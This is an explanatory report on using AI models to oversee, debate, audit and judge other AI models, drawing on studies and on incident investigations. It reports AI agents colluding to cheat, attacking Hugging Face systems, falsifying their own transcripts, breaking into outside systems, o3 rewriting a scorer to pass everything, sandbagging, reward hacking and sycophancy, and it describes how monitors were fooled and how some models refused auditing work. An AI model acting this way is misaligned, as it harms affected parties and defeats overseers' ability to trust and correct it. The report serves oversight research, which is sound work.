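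In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. Having a model train a more capable one is close to what recursive oversight would require. But Sonnet 5 had been working to raise that audit score, so the 65% is weaker evidence than a result on a benchmark it had not optimised for.

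### How oversight fares as the gap grows

Small differences in ability may hide problems that appear when the model under supervision is far ahead. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with four games between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it:

- Mafia, where five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them
- Debate, where the overseer has to pick the correct side after hearing two models argue
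- Backdoor Code, where the opponent hides a malicious function in a program
- Wargames, where the opponent tries to escape from a fictional AI company

They gave each model an Elo rating in each role, as in chess. If G is the overseer's rating and H is the opponent's, the overseer's chance of winning is

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer has a 50% chance of winning against an opponent with the same rating, and about a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher. A model that is 400 points ahead in general ability may have a larger or smaller lead in a particular game, so the researchers used Chatbot Arena ratings to estimate how skill in each role rises with general ability.

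They then calculated how often a chain of overseers would succeed, with each trusted model overseeing a somewhat stronger one. With a total gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, the whole chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates fall further as the gap grows. Debate's rate is much higher only because an overseer that guesses would win half the time.

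Adding more oversight steps helps in some games. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater ability improved overseers more than it improved their opponents, so it helps to use the strongest overseer that people can already trust. In Backdoor Code, greater ability improved opponents more, mainly because stronger opponents were better at writing backdoors that worked, though their working backdoors were no harder to spot.

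These percentages aren't predictions for real systems, because they come from trends fitted to models that are now old, playing simplified games under instructions to misbehave. Engels and colleagues also assume that each step succeeds or fails independently. Their finding that the effect of a gap depends on the task is more durable, and it means that a good record in one kind of oversight is weak evidence about performance in another.

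### Recent tests of debate

In a debate, the judge may be able to rely on one model to expose another's mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 decisions by human participants on little-known scientific and technical subjects. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing claims. In the main comparison, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. When people instead questioned a single model arguing for one answer, their accuracy didn't improve.

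This is encouraging, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two claims. People began below 50% because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the subject. The AI judges had no planted belief. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The title's contrast between humans and AI models is easy to misread, because both models remained far more accurate than the people and had much less room to improve.

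*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a plausible explanation for the mixed results. In its version of debate, one model answers a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims, for example by working through an input that the critic said would make a program fail. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it.

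When the critic helped, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing, so a developer could get most of the benefit from one independent criticism. The explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings of critic and judge, but developers can test it before relying on a particular pair.

Debate may matter more during training, when a model can learn to exploit a fixed judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using verdicts from a weaker Gemini model as the reward. With the judge alone, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. With a critic trained to find faults, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Training on correct answers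 reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using correct answers.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every round by writing very long criticisms, so the researchers had to penalise it for exceeding a limit of at most 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think this sort of exploitation is probably the default without such limits, although short criticisms can leave out useful detail. The researchers could tell when the critic was winning without being truthful because they knew the correct answers. A developer would find this much harder to tell on a question about a model's values.

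### Searching for a planted flaw

An auditor has a harder job than a debate judge, because nobody tells it which claim to examine. In 2025 Anthropic created a test for auditors by training a model that could appear helpful while pursuing a hidden objective, which was to get high ratings for their own sake. The model first learned about errors in preference models, then learned to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. Four teams of people who didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three found it.

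People can't audit the same model afresh once they know what is wrong with it, which makes it hard to compare auditing methods. AI auditors can start afresh each time. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for AI auditors to investigate, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An auditor built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. Another language model decided whether any guess was correct.

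Using only ordinary conversation, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The most useful addition was a second model that wrote many varied openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. Most of the gain came from models trained on made-up documents describing their behaviour. The gain was small for models trained on example conversations, and largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing.

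The auditor didn't always make good use of evidence. Some tools produced useful clues when the researchers tested them separately but didn't help the auditor, because it underused them, couldn't pick out the clues or misunderstood them. When given summaries of earlier Petri audits, it detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17. But it became worse at finding a behaviour concerning animal welfare, and its overall success rate fell to 30.9%.

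These are failures of recognition, and they may reflect the limits of a small, inexpensive auditor more than those of the best available ones. But the test also made the auditor's task easier, because the auditor knew that something was wrong and could make ten guesses. Its success rate therefore doesn't show how often it would accuse a harmless model. Planted flaws can also be easier to find than real ones. For a later game, Anthropic trained three models to sabotage its internal work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to evade detection.

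### Judges that make the same mistakes

A developer who doesn't trust one judge can use several. Suppose three judges each miss 20% of cases of misconduct. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of the cases. But suppose half of each judge's misses have a common cause, such as a persuasive excuse that fools them all. Then all three miss 10% of cases because of the common cause, and about another 0.1% by coincidence. Adding more judges with the same weakness would not reduce that 10%.

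Two accurate models will often agree even if their mistakes are independent, so agreement alone doesn't show that they share mistakes. If each is right 90% of the time, independent models will both be right or both be wrong in 82% of cases. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce, and counts a shared mistake only when both give the same wrong answer. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

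Nine AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with 41%). Choosing a judge from another family therefore does not remove this bias if the two families make similar mistakes.

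Goel and colleagues found a related pattern in weak-to-strong training. Students gained more when their mistakes differed from their teacher's, because each model had knowledge that the other lacked. These results are correlations from multiple-choice questions, so they don't prove that similarity causes the bias or that the bias would be as strong in an audit.

Two newer studies estimate how many independent judges a panel is really worth. If n judges' mistakes have an average correlation of ρ, the usual approximation is

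effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have produced fewer than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were wrong about 9% of the time.

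*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) included newer models as judges. The judges chose the better of two answers, using RewardBench for general quality and PKU-SafeRLHF for safety. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different developers, but on RewardBench they made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

| Panel | Test | Average judge's accuracy | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
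|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | RewardBench | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | RewardBench | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and five small ones | RewardBench | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |
| Five small open models | PKU-SafeRLHF | 65% | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | PKU-SafeRLHF | 71% | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Six leading models and five small ones | PKU-SafeRLHF | 67% | 3.1 | 71.3% |

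The strongest panel was the most accurate on RewardBench even though its judges were the least independent, so greater independence did not make up for lower accuracy. On safety, the leading models' advantage nearly vanished, and the mixed panel did slightly better than the others. Part of the correlation between judges' errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key were wrong on 4% of items, three otherwise independent judges that each agreed with it 92% of the time would show a correlation of about 0.4, a little below the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured for the GPT, Claude and Grok panel.

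It isn't clear whether alignment training causes the shared mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues gave three small models a form of preference training, the correlation between their mistakes fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Goel and colleagues saw a stronger trend among models trained to follow instructions. Either way, a developer can't assume two judges are independent just because different companies trained them.

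Letting judges talk to each other may make their answers worse. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, discussion and voting didn't significantly improve AI panels of any size. When all the judges on a panel were copies of one model, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. The reverse happened in panels that mixed models, which is a good reason to vary the judges if they are going to discuss a case.

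### Errors that build up along a chain

Small errors can also add up when each model helps to supervise or train the next. In the ten-link chain that illustrated recursive reward modelling, each handover had an independent 5% chance of failing, so all ten would succeed about 60% of the time (0.95^10). If the same weakness caused every failure, all ten could succeed as much as 95% of the time. But when that weakness did appear, every later model might have it, and none would be well placed to notice it.

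A defender can reply that people can check the result of each handover and stop when they find a flaw. If they catch and repair four flaws in five, the chance of an undetected failure at each step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance that all ten handovers succeed rises to about 90%. Wen and colleagues reported that checking their agents' ideas took far less time than coming up with them would have. The agents in the August study had to write a short paper on each method before seeing its results, which makes checking easier.

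The benefit depends on how far along the chain people can follow the work. If they can check only the first five handovers, the chance that all ten hold is 0.99^5 × 0.95^5, or about 74%. Wen and colleagues expect that agents trained only to get good results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, and suggest training them to remain understandable.

The other half of the reply is to vary the judges, and the mixed panel's result on safety gives this some support. But a developer needs cases with trusted answers to find out which judges err on the same cases. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and others that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of trusted answers needed by more than half.

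## AI auditors in real investigations and products

Investigators of a real incident rarely have trusted answers to check an AI auditor against, and they may need its verdicts within days. One of the fullest public accounts of such an investigation concerns OpenAI. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a test of hacking skills found a way to communicate and began cheating together. About 700 of them then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

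### Too much evidence to read

OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, investigate on its premises for six days over three visits. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Even at one million tokens each, one person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

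The investigators therefore had agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Nearly all the others ran on a research model that OpenAI had since made inaccessible. The analysis used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

In a typical search, Sol checked every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people, and rated each example's importance from 1 to 5. Another Sol agent then read the top-rated examples and a random sample, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators ran twelve such searches on the full set of transcripts, but didn't have time to read much of the analysis for three of them.

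They checked the most important claims by hand and asked the agents to set out their evidence. They also read many messages and passages themselves, though the agents had usually picked the passages. Reading them can expose a false claim about a passage, but it can't reveal an important passage that the agents left out. The passages were also hard to understand out of context, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

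The agents were more useful for questions whose answers people could easily verify. During the second visit, the investigators asked an agent to identify who wrote each message in a random sample, to check how much of the evidence they had. It identified the writers of only 3 of the 15 messages about the attack. A more thorough search by OpenAI identified 6, so the agent had missed half of those it could have found, but either figure meant that most of the relevant transcripts were missing. OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set, in which an agent found the exact action behind 93 of 100 sampled messages.

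### Errors, sympathy and possible deception

Some of the agents' mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed that some of the attacking agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. A later search specifically for falsified entries found 96 such transcripts but missed others. METR expects that other errors remain.

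METR also found that Sol often "uncritically adopt[ed] the perspective" of the agent it was reviewing, much as AI judges had done in laboratory tests. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, and gave the change an innocent-sounding description. The Sol agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another Sol agent to look again, it suggested that the first account may have overstated how serious the behaviour was. It argued that the other agents on the message board had approved the change and that, as far as the attacker knew, the project's owner might have approved it too.

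A second opinion from the same model made the judgement worse. METR did not see either agent lie outright, which suggests that they failed more at recognition and independence than at honesty. Both reviewers had the relevant facts but gave too much weight to the attacker's point of view.

This weakness affects some of METR's conclusions more than others. The investigators counted messages mostly with simple text-matching rules, which can miscount but can't sympathize with the agents. Their conclusion that the agents rarely tried to deceive people came from Sol's reading of the transcripts, and a reader sympathetic to the agents would tend to undercount deception.

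The investigators also had no protection against Sol deceiving them in its analysis. Sol had cooperated with other agents in conduct it knew to be unwanted, and METR worried that reading about this collusion might encourage more of it. The investigators noticed no lies in Sol's analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed any. Greenblatt says they had no strong reason to expect sabotage. That is fair, but finding no lies is weak evidence of Sol's honesty, because Sol did most of the investigating.

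Even so, METR says that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the available time without AI. It also thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. But reading the evidence would have taken people decades, so without the agents most of it would have gone unread.

Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, is more pessimistic and thinks that overseeing AI agents is getting harder faster than AI is getting better at helping. The investigators learned about the falsified entries, and about an agent that had coordinated much of the cheating, only on their last visit. The incident was not easy to understand even though the analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they were studying. One investigation can't establish the trend Greenblatt describes, but this one is evidence that an equally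 capable overseer may not be enough.

### A search that overlooked an incident

Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet during security tests, and reported three incidents in July 2026. The search had missed a group of transcripts containing a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Staff came across that group in August while collecting material for METR.

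Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, to select the 9.2 million that Claude reviewed. This wider search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but four cases are a small test, because a search that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16.

Anthropic's AI search of transcripts found the PyPI incident but missed the transcripts of the fourth incident altogether, so a more perceptive judge would not have helped with those. A separate monitor, which Anthropic tested afterwards, accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Keith Klain, who writes about software testing, conflates these two failures in *Confidently Incorrect* (2026), complaining that the AI reviewed more than 140,000 transcripts and still missed the behaviour it was looking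 for because the model's reasoning convinced it.

Other automated safeguards did well on the same incidents. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch this behaviour. The filters that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents Anthropic studied in depth. Their task may be easier, since these systems can stop a dangerous action without determining whether the model sincerely believed it was harmless. Anthropic also tested them after it knew what had happened.

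Individual cases like these can't give an error rate. To learn how many mistakes remain in the analysis of the Hugging Face attack, people would have to do the reading they delegated to Sol. Companies and journalists pay more attention to oversight that fails than to oversight that works, so published cases are a poor guide to how often it fails. A single case also can't show what alignment training contributed. Sol's sympathy for the attackers could come from that training, from its similarity to them, or from reading their side at great length. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give the same transcripts to auditors with different training and compare their verdicts with trusted ones.

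### Error rates on labelled transcripts

METR (2025) had already created a set of agent transcripts that people had checked for misbehaviour, which is part of what such a comparison needs. The best AI monitors scored 0.96 at detecting reward hacking and 0.91 at detecting sandbagging (hiding ability). Each score is the chance that a monitor rates a random bad transcript as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing would score 0.5. Rewriting the agents' reasoning to be shorter, vaguer or in several languages made little difference. Given what happened with the PyPI record, clear but wrong reasoning may be harder for a monitor to handle than reasoning that is hard to follow.

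In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When they allowed false alarms on 5% of the good transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. This is good evidence that models can recognize misconduct, at least when they know what kind to look for.

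Some of the cases were easy, though. Every auditor caught one in which OpenAI's o3 had changed the scoring function to always give a pass and had written in its reasoning that the official scorer would now accept every submission as correct. In most of the sandbagging cases, researchers had told a model to sabotage its task and then edited those instructions out of its reasoning, so the results may not carry over to a model that sandbags unprompted.

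Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have persuaded them, but kept the wording close to METR's so that the results would be comparable. The Hugging Face investigators had similar trouble until OpenAI gave them a version of Sol without its filters for hacking material. Training and filters that keep a model away from harmful material can therefore make it less useful as an auditor, because auditors have to read such material. Investigators can at least see when a model refuses, whereas they may not notice when it falsely reports that all is well.

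Even an accurate auditor produces mostly false alarms when misconduct is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts are bad, and the auditor detects 80% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. It catches 80 bad transcripts, misses 20, and raises 495 false alarms (5% of 9,900). Only about one alert in seven is real. The same auditor looks much better or worse if the number of bad transcripts changes:

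| Bad transcripts in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | about 500 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 450 | 64% |

If 100 of 10,000 transcripts were bad, people would have to read only 575, but they would miss 20 of the bad ones. An auditor that flagged transcripts more readily would catch more of these, but it would also raise more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested aren't suitable where people need to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

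An estimate can be accurate even when most alerts are false, because a developer who knows the auditor's error rates can correct for them:

share that is bad = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, the auditor flags 5.75% of the transcripts, and (5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) gives the correct answer, 1%. If the false alarm rate on these transcripts is really 6% but the developer still assumes 5%, the auditor flags 6.74% and the estimate rises to 2.3%. If 20% of the transcripts were bad, the same mistake would raise the estimate only to about 21%. The method therefore suits common misbehaviour much better than rare misbehaviour, unless the developer has measured the false alarm rate very precisely on similar transcripts.

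### Investigating without a checklist

Auditors do much worse when nobody tells them what to look for. *How good are slop-vestigators?*, named after Greenblatt's half-joking term for the Hugging Face inquiry, introduces a benchmark based on another incident, in which OpenAI agents used an obscure German wiki as a message board. People had already investigated that incident, and the benchmark uses 38 findings from their report that an investigator could also reach from the logs. AI investigators received the logs and had to work out what had happened and why. Their scores depended mostly on how many of the 38 findings their reports covered.

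Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 51.5%, although the weaker Opus 4.8 took over during some of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% with ten minutes to work and 48.6% with two hours. Some findings were missing because of poor choices about what to report. GPT-6 Astra scored only 38.4%, but its coverage improved more than any other tested model's when it could write a longer report, so it had been leaving out problems it could find.

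OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the agents came from inside an AI company. To test whether the models were protecting their own developer, the benchmark's creators altered the logs so that the agents appeared to be Anthropic's. OpenAI's models still did much worse than the others at suggesting this origin, and the creators found no statistically significant sign of loyalty to one company. They put the chance of a deliberate cover-up at about 5%. One reader objected that the models might recognise their own writing style, which changing the names wouldn't hide. Whatever the cause, an investigator who used only OpenAI's models could easily have missed who was responsible, and adding another developer's model would have been a simple precaution.

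Claude Fable 5.1 graded the reports, though it had refused to write any itself. On a trial report, its scores were within 0.1 of the benchmark creators' scores on 26 of 30 findings, but the creators had seen its scores and changed some of their own, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. The benchmark also supplies all the evidence at the start, whereas the investigators in the Hugging Face case had to realise that most of the transcripts were missing and ask for them.

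### Deciding whether to release a model

Companies also rely on automated tests and user ratings when they decide whether a model is ready to release. These failed to show that a GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which combined with other changes to weaken the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The automated evaluations looked good, and users in a limited trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It began withdrawing the update three days after the launch.

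This was a failure of learning, because the model learned to seek approval. An AI judge trained to predict the same ratings would probably have favoured the update too. But a judge told to look for sycophancy might have caught it, so the case counts more against using those ratings as the standard than against AI judges in general.

Anthropic now tests new models before release by using its own models as both auditor and judge. Its pilot risk report (Anthropic, 2025) includes the auditor's starting instructions, the prompts for the auditor and the judge, and transcripts of the tests. Outsiders can see from these what the judge was told to look for, but not how often it is right.

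Anthropic tried its audit on the three models it had trained to sabotage its work. It reports that the automated auditor exposed only one of them by itself. A person found the evidence against the other two by reading some of the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. The AI's scores were thus a useful guide to what to read, even though its own conclusions missed two of the three models.

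The audits also did not reveal how badly Claude Mythos 5 would behave in the PyPI incident. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. But it had never run a test using a security exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real. The failure was due more to the choice of tests than to the judge.

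Anthropic has since added such a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so neither a person nor an AI judge can tell from these runs what they would do in a real one. Asking Mythos 5 about the original incident was not much help either, because it was more willing to admit possible harm when investigators told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Anthropic therefore also reran the model from points in the original record with altered evidence, and examined its internal activity.

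Developers also use AI auditors to review past use. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) describes how Anthropic discovered that safeguards had not been working on a system for collecting feedback from contractors. Claude Sonnet 5 scanned the conversations that Anthropic had kept, and people read 62 that it flagged as high-risk. None gave an attacker useful help. This is reassuring about those 62 but is little evidence about the conversations that Sonnet 5 did not flag. If people read a random sample of 300 unflagged conversations and found no misuse, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the unflagged conversations contained any.
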